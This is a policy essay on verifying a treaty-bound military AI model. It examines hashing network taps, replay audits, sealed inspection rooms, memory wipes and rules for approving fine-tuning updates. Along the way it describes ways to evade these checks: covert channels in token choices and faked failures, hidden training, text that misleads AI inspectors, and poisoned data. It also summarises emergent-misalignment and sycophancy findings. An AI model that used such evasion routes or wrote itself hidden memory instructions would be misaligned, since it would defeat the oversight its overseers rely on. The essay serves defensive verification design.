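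B would also give up some shortcuts. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the large model accepts or rejects them, often doubling or tripling the speed. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to replay this but have not tested it. A server that runs M one token at a time would be easier to check. For any remaining variation, Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the server settle near-ties between tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, leaving an attacker even fewer choices.

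The harder problem is secrecy. The rechecking computer must hold M's weights, the code that runs them, B's radar reports and M's memory of past encounters. If A built the computer, B would fear that it sends these to A. If B built it, B could load N on both machines. This conflict hardly arises in the study of weight theft, because one company owns both servers and wants the check to work.

B can protect the weights by limiting how much data the computer sends out. Even if A had hidden a transmitter that leaked 1,000 bits a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. But the location of a radar station fits in a few dozen bits, and a valuable training method may fit on a page, which the transmitter could send in less than a minute. So B should let only the verdict out. If the verdict is a single "yes" or "no" for each day's orders, a malicious computer could still leak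 one bit a day by falsely answering "no", but each false answer would trigger an investigation.

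## Watching a whole data centre: the network-tap design

Rechecking M's orders can show that M wrote them, but not what else the same machines are doing. B could pass every check on M while using the rest of the data centre to train N, or to run a planning model that A has never heard of. Baker and colleagues' subgoal 2.A covers this kind of undeclared work in a data centre that the verifier knows about.

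*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a design that Naci Cankaya and four colleagues published in April 2026, is based on the fact that a secret computation is of little use to B until its results leave the data centre. A therefore watches the cables that connect the data centre to the outside world rather than looking inside the chips, and B has to account for everything that passes through those cables.

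### Hashing everything that crosses the wall

Every cable into the building runs through a gateway. Network traffic travels in packets, each with a payload, such as a prompt or an answer, and a header of addresses and sequence numbers. B could hide messages in spare header fields or in the timing of packets, so the gateway overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields must hold unpredictable numbers for ordinary security reasons, and whoever chose those numbers could hide messages in them. The two states therefore choose them jointly. Each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them.

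The gateway then hashes the payloads in groups and sends A only the hashes. A's own processor does the hashing, so B needs to know that the processor sends nothing else. An optical splitter, made of fused glass fibres that divide the light between them, gives B a copy of everything the processor sends. B computes the same hashes from its own records and compares the two sets. The hashes also pass through a device of B's that sends them on at regular intervals, so that A's processor cannot signal through its timing. A second splitter lets A check that B forwarded the hashes unchanged. Each state trusts its own processor, and the parts both must trust are simple optical components, which inspectors can examine far more thoroughly than a chip.

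B keeps the original traffic for as long as A may ask about it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 chips that together write 200 million tokens a second, wastefully assuming that each token is sent in its own 200-byte message. A year's records would take up about 1,260 petabytes. The hard disks to hold them would cost €22.5 million, under 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

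A hash protects a long text better than a short one, because A could hash every likely short message and look for a match. By the team's calculation, one specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. This matters for B because M's orders are short and formulaic. If a hash covered only "Patrol 4 should hold", A could work out the order almost as soon as M gave it.

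B could still leak some information by pretending that machines had failed at chosen moments. On 200,000 chips, this might carry about 1,000 bits a day. The choice of words in a model's answers would carry far more. The tolerance that Rinberg and colleagues' replay test needs lets each token hide about 0.1 bits. At full capacity, 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. Exact replay would fix this by removing the tolerance.

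Even 1,000 bits a day would be too much for A, because B could use them to send out a decision, though not a newly trained model. An order such as "board the lead vessel at dawn" fits in a few dozen bytes. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that secret computation combined with a very low-bandwidth channel remains a risk, and they leave it to other measures, such as accounting for how busy the chips are.

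So far this is a design. A software simulation of the gateway handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Its designers argue that existing equipment does each of the separate jobs at full speed, and that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Random challenges in a sealed room

The hashes prove nothing until A makes B explain some of them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for MIRI, describes how this could work:

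1. A picks some hashes at random, after the traffic has passed.
2. B sends the traffic behind them to a sealed room inside its own data centre, with a record of the model, software and settings that produced it.
3. The room contains at least three small clusters of computers from different suppliers. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
4. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the computation, and checks that the model is on a list that both states have approved.
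5. The room releases a verdict only if the clusters agree, and both states see exactly what leaves.

If B cannot produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed the challenge. If the rerun gives a different output, B may have lied about the computation or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. If the clusters disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties also investigate. A's cluster could leak one bit of information each time by disagreeing on purpose, so Cankaya wants an agreed limit on how often the clusters may disagree.

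Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI servers, which neither state can fully vet. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple device that A trusts gives the job to a powerful server that A does not trust, but withholds the output that B reported. Without that output, a compromised server cannot fake a match.

The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. If 3,000 randomly chosen computations all replay correctly, A can be 95 per cent confident that no more than one in 1,000 is false, whether the data centre ran a million computations or a trillion. Random checks work well for detecting training, which takes a great many computations. They would probably miss a single decisive order, so A should still recheck every order from M.

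Comparing hashes is a simple way to check that a model is on the approved list, but deciding which models belong on the list is harder. A data centre that also serves B's businesses runs many models, and A has examined only M. Cankaya suggests admitting a model if it passes a standard set of tests, but B could train a model to pass them.

A listed model can also do forbidden work. For example, B might ask an approved commercial model to plan the seizure of the strait. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect, because the model, the software and the computation are all genuine. He proposes that AI inspectors in the sealed room read the sampled text, and cites a design in which the inspector may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The text might contain instructions meant to mislead the inspector, and he lists defending against this as an open problem.

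### Too little bandwidth to train

*AI 2040*, a proposal from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the same parts on a much larger scale. Part of its "Plan A" would confine declared data centres to running approved models on approved software, and prevent them from training new ones. Taps and replay would check what ran. Memory wipes and bandwidth limits would make training difficult even if the checks missed it.

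The first relies on the fact that machines have to communicate more to train a model than to run one. Developers train a large model on many racks (cabinets of chips) at once. Each rack works out from its own share of the data how the weights should change, and the racks combine their results every few seconds. A rack that only runs a model needs to exchange only prompts and answers. Data centres usually have a very fast internal network for training and a second network for prompts and answers. The proposal would physically remove the internal network.

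Removing the internal network would not slow training much on its own. By one rough estimate, it carries about 4 terabytes a second per rack, and the second network carries about 1 terabyte a second, so the second network needs a limit as well. A rack serving a language model probably sends and receives a few megabytes a second after compression, so a limit of 10 megabytes a second might not hinder it.

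An update to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, is 10¹² bytes. At the limit of 10⁷ bytes a second, it takes 10⁵ seconds to send, or about 28 hours. Without the limit, it would take about one second.

One objection is that some training methods need little communication. Developers trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model, by letting each group of machines work alone for 30 steps and then share an update compressed by a factor of 146. The same compression would shrink a trillion-weight model's 4-terabyte update (at four bytes per weight) to about 27 gigabytes, which takes about 46 minutes to send at the limit. If 30 steps take five minutes, training becomes about ten times slower. The person who made this estimate was aiming for a 1,000-fold slowdown, because the most optimistic figure in *AI 2040* leaves about a thousandth of the world's AI computing unmonitored,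 so slowing the declared machines further would gain little.

The tenfold figure is uncertain. Covenant-72B used only 20 groups of machines, while a leading model would need thousands. Covenant-72B's developers also did not compare it with the same model trained in the usual way. A method of this kind matched ordinary training in a controlled comparison, but that test used a model with 2 billion weights, 16 groups of machines and 16-fold compression. Nobody has published a test of such methods at the scale of a leading model.

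Incoming traffic also needs a limit. Otherwise a small undeclared facility could do the training itself, use the declared machines to generate its training data, and keep sending them new weights. Services that process or generate video need far more bandwidth in one direction or the other, and raising the limits for them would weaken the barrier.

M needs much less bandwidth than a commercial service. A 300-token order takes up 60 kilobytes even if each token travels in its own 200-byte message. A could probably limit M's racks to 10 kilobytes a second, and the trillion-weight update would then take more than three years.

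### Wiping memory and reloading approved weights

The second measure is to periodically erase everything in a rack's memory, prove that the erasure happened, and then reload only approved weights. One critic asked why the contents of memory matter if A checks everything that leaves the building. One of the proposal's authors replied that wiping is a backup in case the checks miss something or information gets out by another route.

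Wiping is most useful when combined with the bandwidth limit. After a wipe, a rack that had been secretly training restarts from the approved weights. To resume, it must receive all the changes made since training began, which by then affect nearly every weight and are much harder to compress than a single update. If A wiped the racks every 12 hours, each could receive at most 432 gigabytes between wipes, less than half of what a one-terabyte model would need.

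The proof of erasure works by filling the memory with data that B cannot quickly recreate. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes experiments with it by the engineering company Amodo Design. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the machine expands it into a value, or label, for each location in its memory. The label for location *n* is

L(*n*) = H(*n* ‖ L(*p*₁) ‖ … ‖ L(*p*ₖ)),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are earlier locations and H again hashes the joined strings. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each reply. If B kept a hidden model in some of the memory, it would have to recompute the missing labels, each of which depends on a long chain of others. In one of Amodo's set-ups, the processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed, and recreating a label took at least 65,536. All the machines must be wiped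 together, because otherwise B could move the hidden model from one to another.

On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a credit card, the method erased more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. The team then measured its speed on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips and scaled the results up to a tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system. They projected that erasing everything except the disks would take about 43 minutes, and that including the disks would take about 24 hours. The disks add so much time because the larger system has 15 terabytes of them, and a one-terabyte disk advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second averaged about 160 when the team filled it. Writing to several disks in parallel might shorten the 24 hours. The team corrected the post once, after finding that its first results omitted part of the security requirement.

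A wipe may also miss a lot of storage. A commentator calculated from Amodo's figures that the full 24-hour procedure would leave more than 100 terabytes unwiped in a rack, enough for a hundred models of one terabyte each. Disks contain spare storage that the computer cannot normally reach, but an owner could use it by reprogramming them. samdorey expects a stripped-down operating system to reduce the unwipeable memory to less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes), but that would not deal with the spare storage on the disks. Even one gibibyte could hold a model with a billion weights at one byte each.

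The proposer replied that racks that only run models do not need disks, so the data centre could keep all its storage elsewhere. A daily 43-minute wipe would then take up about 3 per cent of the day. The proposer also suggested that A could use the fast internal network to fill the racks with random data from its own servers, which might take only minutes. Nobody has tested either arrangement at the scale of a rack.

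Reloading a one-terabyte model at 10 megabytes a second would take more than a day, so each rack needs a separate fast connection that delivers only files whose hashes are on the approved list. B would also have to restore M's memory of past encounters, which changes too often to be on the list. If the memory is text, it is small enough to go through the slow connection, where the taps would record it.

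### Telling running from training by size

If A's own computer replays the work, A can read the program and check that it is on the list. B may refuse to allow this. A could then let B's computers do the replay and check only that the hashes match, but A would not know whether the program was running a model or training one.

Reuter and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish them by size alone. B first commits to a fixed file of weights and code. It must then divide all the traffic into pairs, each made up of an input and the output it led to, and keep every input, every output and the computation between them below agreed limits. Ordinary use of a model meets these conditions easily, because even a million-token input is only about 2 megabytes and the committed file supplies everything else needed to reproduce the answer.

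Training a model on a trillion tokens, which is 30 to 100 times fewer than developers now use, would exceed the limits on both input and computation by a factor of about a million. B could try to disguise the training as many small steps, each no bigger than an ordinary request. But every step needs the result of the previous one, and that result is not in the committed file, so it would have to come in as input. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the weights and the other running values that training needs total 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times the size of a million-token prompt. Compression would help B, but it would have to shrink the data by a very large factor.

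These estimates come from one of the method's developers. An outside analyst who found the idea promising had not yet worked out whether it works. The limits are also meant to stop large training runs. A million-token input leaves room for very long instructions, which might change a model's behaviour considerably.

### Replaying a whole fleet exactly

Thinking Machines Lab showed that a single server can be made to give identical results every time. A data centre has thousands of servers with different chips and software versions, and engineers are always replacing parts. Any of these differences or replacements can change the order in which numbers are added, and so change the results.

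Cankaya replies that an exact replay needs only five facts: the chip type, the exact weights, how the work was divided among the chips, the software versions, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes while a model is running, and it can be recorded as one number. With these facts, software on a different machine can imitate the original order of additions. He has demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with an unoptimized program. The slowdown may be tolerable if A replays only a small sample.

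Traffic that does not come from a model, such as remote logins by engineers, file loading and messages from the software that assigns work, may be harder to reproduce. If B cannot reproduce this traffic, it can hide information in it. Cankaya asks other specialists how much of it they could make reproducible.

Replay also does not account for idle capacity. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough traffic replays correctly, the machines cannot have had time for hidden work. But a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and typically uses less than half of its arithmetic capacity. Nobody has shown how to fill the rest with harmless work without slowing the service badly.

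Accidental faults also matter more across a fleet. If one computation in a million failed to replay because of a hardware error, and A checked 3,000 a day, A would see about one false alarm a year. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would see one roughly every three days. Cankaya wants the parties to measure these rates before the system goes into use, and to agree on stages of investigation that end in a finding of either error or cheating. Otherwise, B could dismiss every real violation as a fault.

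### What each check exposes

The checks that tell A most are also the ones that bring it closest to B's secrets.

| Check | What A learns | What B exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on bandwidth | Large-scale training would be slow | Very little |
| Memory wipe | The erased memory held no hidden model at that moment | The size of its memory |
| Hashes of all traffic | B cannot rewrite its records later | How much traffic there is, and when |
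| Replay on B's computers | Outputs follow from committed files and small inputs | The sizes of inputs and outputs |
| Replay on A's computers | Which program and model ran, and what for | Weights, code and prompts, to a machine A built |

This leads to a general objection to verification between rivals, which is that any measure strong enough to convince A may harm B more than the agreement benefits it. Less intrusive evidence is often easier to fake. Sensors outside the building could measure its power use without access to any data, but a program can be written to produce a chosen pattern of power use. At one researcher's request, an AI model wrote a training program whose power use traced the outline of a reclining man.

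Cankaya's sealed room is meant to give A the assurance in the last row of the table without the exposure. A's computer has access to the secrets, but it is inside B's building and can send out only what B's computer agrees with. Cankaya is much stricter about leaks from this room than from the rest of the data centre, because even a few bits about a model or a customer might matter. The room might need only three racks, so guarding it closely is practical.

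How much the room reduces the conflict depends on whether it can withstand an attack by a state, and there has been little testing of this. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* cites an assessment by Amodo Design that ranks testing against a deliberate attacker among the least developed parts of the field. Lucid, which has a commercial interest in the subject, plans an 18-month project in which one group builds verification equipment and another tries to defeat it.

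*AI 2040* proposes making most of the information open by default, which would avoid some of the conflict. That may work for commercial models, but B will not publish its radar data. B could instead move M into a small separate building and accept the strictest checks there, since A has already inspected M's weights. But A mainly worries that N is running in one of B's other data centres. Those would hold B's most valuable commercial and military secrets, so that is where B would have the strongest reasons to offer only the checks in the upper rows of the table.

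## Changes after inspection: fine-tuning experiments and approval in advance

The checks described so far compare the running model with a file that A has inspected. A can use them to detect a change, but not to tell whether it matters. B will have honest reasons to change M. B's engineers may find that M mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft, or A's coastguard may adopt new tactics that M handles badly. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples of the desired behaviour. A and B have to settle in the treaty how much fine-tuning M can go through before A's inspection stops being good evidence about it.

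### Narrow training, broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to the training examples. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a paper released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned version did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The team then asked both models a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects. The fine-tuned version gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that humans should be slaves to AI, while the original model gave none.

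Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment and found it in several models. How the behaviour spreads from one task to others remains unclear, according to Nature Asia. The team also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on secure code and another on insecure code that users had requested for a good reason, such as a computer security class. Neither showed the effect, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code itself.

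The training used very little data. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, they totaled 3 million tokens, or one ten-millionth of a 30-trillion-token training run.

Later studies found the effect much less reliable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared insecure-code and secure-code versions of 12 openly available models, training all but one of them twice with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, came out significantly worse in both runs. Three more did so in only one of two runs, and seven showed no such effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dickson in which fine-tuned open models gave misaligned answers well under 1 per cent of the time, though still about ten times as often as the unmodified models. The version Dickson trained on insecure code with a good reason attached was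 also worse than the unmodified model, so it was not a clean control.

Newer models may be less susceptible to the effect. Of the eight open models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed the least, and size made no clear difference. But the researchers used only one training seed for each combination of model and data. All eight models also became less coherent, so some of the apparent misalignment may have been a loss of ability.

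The most awkward finding for A comes from *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), where a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. The cure turned out to come largely from a difference in the length of the answers. With the lengths evened out, the researchers could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. The models' internal values drifted back and forth whether the models were getting better or worse, so monitoring those values gave little warning. An A expert reviewing proposed training examples would look for hostile content and probably never think to check the length of the answers.

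These replications are somewhat reassuring for a company deciding whether to fine-tune a customer-service model, because most narrow training does little harm. But A needs to know what a particular round of training will do to M, and the studies show that nobody can yet predict this well. M's good behaviour at the inspection would not settle the question either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites an experiment with four versions of a model, each given different early training data. All four showed the effect after narrow fine-tuning, including the one with the lowest rate of misaligned answers beforehand.

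### An update that passed its tests

In the experiments, the researchers chose harmful training data on purpose. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that unintentionally made the model flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

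The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The company's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and went ahead with the update.

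If B updated M, both states might make the same mistake in good faith, because their tests would cover only the behaviour that somebody had thought to test. They would also be less likely to notice the mistake afterwards. OpenAI found its error in two days because a vast number of people were using the model, whereas M commands a few dozen ships and might face a serious confrontation once a year. A flaw in how M handles confrontations could therefore go unnoticed until one occurred.

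### Weights and memory

In both cases, engineers trained a new version and then released it, and the weights stayed fixed between releases, as is normal for language models. Some systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements adjust their weights continually in response to users' clicks. Medical software could in principle learn this way, but according to *AEGIS*, the AI medical devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. By June 2026, US regulators had authorised more than 1,500 AI medical devices.

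Many language-model products accumulate memory by storing notes about earlier conversations and inserting them into later prompts. This can change a model's behaviour considerably. OpenAI found that users' stored memories made its model's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The difference matters to A because weights are unreadable numbers, while memory is usually text. Adapters are an intermediate case. Engineers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights that they load alongside the original. Many of the emergent-misalignment experiments used adapters. The original file never changes, so its hash still matches even though the model behaves differently.

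| What B changes | Hash of M's original weights | Can A read the change? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's weights | Changes | No | Reload the old file |
| An adapter loaded beside M | Stays the same | No | Remove the adapter |
| Text in M's memory | Stays the same | Yes | Delete the entry |

The treaty should therefore treat an adapter as a change to the weights and require the hash to cover every weight file the server loads. Memory can follow looser rules, because A can read the log, but it still needs limits. After fifty entries recording that A's vessels ignored warnings, M might well fire sooner on the next one. If M can write free text into its memory, it could also leave itself instructions. The two states could restrict each entry to fixed fields, such as date, position, type of vessel and outcome, and repeat a set of tests every month with the current memory loaded.

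### The case for freezing M

The simplest rule would forbid any change to M's weights. A would inspect M once and record one hash, and any later mismatch would indicate a breach or a fault. B could not disguise an alteration as maintenance. A's experts, who may have spent months studying M's weights, would not have to start again every few weeks.

Freezing M would mostly harm B. M would keep every flaw it had on the day of the inspection, and after studying the weights, A's experts might know those flaws better than B's own engineers. Suppose they had noticed that a certain arrangement of lights makes M mistake a warship for a ferry. A frozen M would make that error every time, and A would have no reason to tell B.

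M's accuracy would also decline as new ships, radar and tactics appeared in the strait. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes the same gradual decline in fixed medical models as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change.

Freezing M makes alterations easy to detect, but it has a less obvious disadvantage for A, because it also makes bypassing M more tempting. Other AI systems would keep improving, and within a year or two B's naval staff might get much better advice from another model. Each time M gave an order that looked worse than that advice, the captains would have more reason to ignore the order.

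### Advance approval for medical devices

Regulators of medical devices have had to find a middle way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices before companies can sell them, and a company that makes a significant change normally has to apply again. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve future changes in advance, as part of the authorisation itself. The company submits a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan for an AI device should contain:

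- *A description of modifications.* The company lists each planned change and the performance it expects afterwards. It states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same update.
- *A modification protocol.* This explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
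- *An impact assessment.* The company sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will reduce the risks.

The company then carries out each change itself. If the plan lists the change and the company has followed the protocol, it records the result and releases the update without asking the FDA. Otherwise it will probably need a new authorisation. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can then seize it or seek an injunction. The agency issued the current guidance in August 2025. It also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

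The FDA gives hypothetical examples of what approval in advance covers. In one, a device sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects real emergencies about as well as the original device did. If the retraining achieves this, the company can release the update. If the company discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, it has to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan did not mention prediction. M's treaty should be stricter. If an update gives M an ability that nobody planned, A should inspect M again whether or not B intends to use the ability.

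Other changes fall outside a plan even when the company has good intentions. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the company makes a change that the plan lists but checks it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The company therefore needs a new authorisation. A plan cannot allow changes to what the device is for, and the FDA will seldom accept one that allows changes to which patients or conditions the device serves. A company also cannot widen its own permission, because changing the plan normally requires a new application.

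Companies have used the scheme cautiously. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7 per cent) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were for radiology. One company has used its plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease without surgery. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original device. The company also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients, and could not use the same patients for training and testing.

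The scheme has two weaknesses that matter for M. A plan covers only the changes a company can foresee when it applies, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says is often impossible for innovative AI devices. A's navy will not announce its new tactics in time for B to list them in a plan. The FDA also relies on tests that the company runs itself. It can do so because it has legal power over the company, and most companies would lose far more from a seizure than they could gain by falsifying a test. A has no such power over B, so A has to take part in the tests.

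### The European rule of one third

The EU's AI Act also recognises changes approved in advance. It requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after any "substantial modification". *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined during the first assessment are exempt, though the Act does not specify how detailed the definition has to be.

The European Commission has a numerical rule for when one company modifies another's general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot. Its *General FAQ* states that the second company becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

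A rule of this kind would be almost useless for M. If training M took 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens, a ten-millionth of M's training data, would take about 10¹⁹ operations, so B could repeat the insecure-code experiment more than three million times before reaching the threshold. The rule also does not cover changes by M's original provider, B, because the Commission regards all later development by the original provider as part of the same model's life.

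The Commission set its threshold for a different purpose, which was to decide who should document a modified model. It set the threshold high so that small companies could adapt models without taking on a large developer's duties, and it expects few modifications to reach it at present. A limit on computation might still be useful to A as one condition among several, because B would find it harder to train a new and much stronger model and call it an update. But the limit would have to be thousands or millions of times lower than a third, and A would learn nothing from it about M's conduct.

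### A joint update channel

The treaty could borrow the FDA's idea of setting the terms in advance and add checks that do not depend on trusting B. An update channel for M might work as follows:

1. *Proposal.* Before any training, B states the purpose of the change, the data and computation it will use, and the tests and pass marks. If B chose the tests afterwards, it could pick the ones that the new version happened to pass.
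2. *Training record.* B provides evidence that the new weights came from the approved version of M, the declared data and the declared program, with no other training in between.
3. *Tests.* Each state tests the new version, using some tests that the other has not seen.
4. *Signatures.* Each state signs the training record and the hash of the new file with its own secret key.
5. *New hash.* The servers load the new file only if it carries both signatures. Inspectors keep a sealed copy of the old one.
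6. *Rollback.* Either state can order a return to the last version that both signed.

The training record links each version to the one before. If *h*ₖ is the hash of version *k*, the record for the next version consists of

(*h*ₖ, H(data), H(program), seed, *h*ₖ₊₁),

where H is the hash function. A could follow the chain from the model now running back to the one its experts inspected. But B could write false entries, so A needs evidence that the declared training really produced *h*ₖ₊₁.

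In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) describe a prototype that extends attestation to training by using a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. The chip signs a certificate covering the training program, the data, the resulting weights and the machine's software. They suggest that a verifier could use the certificate to confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no hidden triggers. But they acknowledge that the prototype does not detect poisoned data, and a certificate for a poisoned data set would still be valid. The prototype worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's cloud with data publicly available online, and no outside party had audited it. Like all such chips, the module would also be vulnerable when the prover owns the building that houses it.

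For a small update, each state could run the same training job on a machine it trusts, then compare hashes of the resulting weights. Aguirre and Millet point out that repeating a training run with the same program and data can give different weights, which would make the comparison useless. Software that adds numbers in a fixed order, as Thinking Machines Lab's does, removes one of the main causes. If both states used such software and the same type of chip, the hashes should match. A job of a few million tokens is small enough for this to be practical, though nobody has tested the method between parties with reasons to cheat. B would have to let A's machine read the training data, which raises the same secrecy problem as recomputing M's orders.

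The tests have to go well beyond the subject of the update. Betley and colleagues trained a model on code, and it gave harmful answers about philosophy, so if A changes how M recognises fishing boats, M's decisions to open fire need new tests too. Reading the training data would also help. At a minute each, A's experts could read 6,000 examples in 100 hours. That would catch crude attempts to poison the data but not the kind of hidden feature that misled the researchers in *An Emergent Mirage*.

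Rollback is the only protection against flaws that both states miss. The FDA suggests that companies consider in advance whether they will need a rollback procedure. M runs on a few servers, so restoring the old version should take much less than OpenAI's 24 hours if that version is already stored on site. In a crisis, however, A might abuse the right to roll back by ordering a return to an older version that it knows how to fool. B should therefore be able to remove a version from the rollback list once it has found a serious flaw in it, as long as at least one jointly signed version remains. A state that distrusts every version on the list could ask for M to switch to a restricted mode, in which the ships keep their distance and refer decisions to human commanders.

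### Twelve small changes

Suppose the treaty allows any update that changes M's decision in no more than 1 per cent of an agreed set of 10,000 scenarios. B makes one update a month, and each is within the limit when A compares it with the previous version. After a year, M might decide differently from the inspected model in 12 per cent of the scenarios, even though A approved every update.

The treaty therefore needs a second limit, which A measures from the inspected original. Let *d*(*X*, *Y*) be the share of scenarios in which versions *X* and *Y* decide differently, let M₀ be the original, and let Mₖ be the version after *k* updates. The two conditions are

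*d*(Mₖ, Mₖ₋₁) ≤ 1% and *d*(Mₖ, M₀) ≤ 5%.

How soon B reaches the second limit depends on how much the updates overlap. The table assumes that each update changes exactly 1 per cent of decisions and that no update restores an original decision.

| Scenarios that the updates affect | After 5 updates | After 6 updates | After 12 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ones each time | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A random 1% each time | 4.9% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
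| Different ones each time | 5% | 6% | 12% |

B can always make five updates, whatever they affect, because five changes of 1 per cent add up to at most 5 per cent. The sixth fails unless it overlaps with earlier updates or undoes some of their effects. Comparing with the original also deals with the problem that OpenAI met, because A tests the combined result of all the changes.

A limit on the total number of changed decisions can still allow a dangerous change. If M might open fire in 200 of the 10,000 scenarios, a 5 per cent limit allows 500 changed decisions, enough to alter all 200. These scenarios need their own limit, perhaps zero unless both states approve each changed decision individually. B could also learn the agreed scenarios and train M to keep its old answers only to those, so A should draw new ones each time, although this adds sampling error. With 1,000 new scenarios, a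 measured difference of 5 per cent is uncertain by about plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, too much to distinguish the fifth update from the sixth. With 10,000, the uncertainty falls to about 0.4 points.

Improvements also use up the allowance. If M stops mistaking ferries for warships, its decisions change in every scenario with a ferry. The FDA's intensive-care example avoids this by limiting change in only one direction. The device may not get much worse at detecting emergencies, but it may reduce false alarms as far as it can. A would accept a similar rule that let M become slower to fire but never quicker, but B would not, because many such updates could leave B with ships that never defend themselves. The limit on decisions to fire therefore has to apply in both directions. A one-sided limit would be enough for recognising vessels, because both states want M to do that accurately.

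Once M has changed by 5 per cent, B must stop updating it or A must inspect it again. The FDA has a similar rule for devices that it clears by comparison with an existing device. A company must normally compare its new device with the existing one as cleared before any planned changes, and can use the updated version only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application. For M, a new inspection would reset the count to zero, so it should be as thorough as the first. If A's experts routinely approved a reset every five months, M could still move up to 12 per cent from the original in a year. A should therefore keep testing M against the first version too, even when the 5 per cent limit is no longer measured from it.

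### A veto, and a source of secrets

Requiring two signatures gives A power over how good M is. If a flaw in M helps A's ships, A can refuse to sign the repair or keep asking for more tests. B would then have an ineffective model and a good excuse to bypass it. A reasonable compromise would let A delay an update once, for perhaps 30 days, without giving a reason, and require a failed test for any objection after that. Requiring a failed test from the start would rule out objections like those of the people who correctly sensed something wrong with GPT-4o but had no failed test to point to.

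The two states could also sort changes into classes. For routine changes, such as better recognition of vessels, they would agree on the test procedure and pass marks in the treaty. B could then make the change as soon as A had repeated the tests, and A would have to base its decision to sign on the results alone. Any change to when M uses force would need A's full consent. Most disputes would be about which class a change belonged to, so the treaty would need a rule for doubtful cases. Treating them as changes to the use of force would be safer, but it would give A a wider veto.

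Proposals also give away information. If B asks to improve M's recognition of small, fast boats at night, A learns that such boats can get past M and can exploit this until the update is running. The training data may reveal more, such as the range of B's radar. Device makers accept a similar exposure because the FDA keeps trade secrets out of its public summaries and does not compete with them, but A and B have no such neutral party between them.

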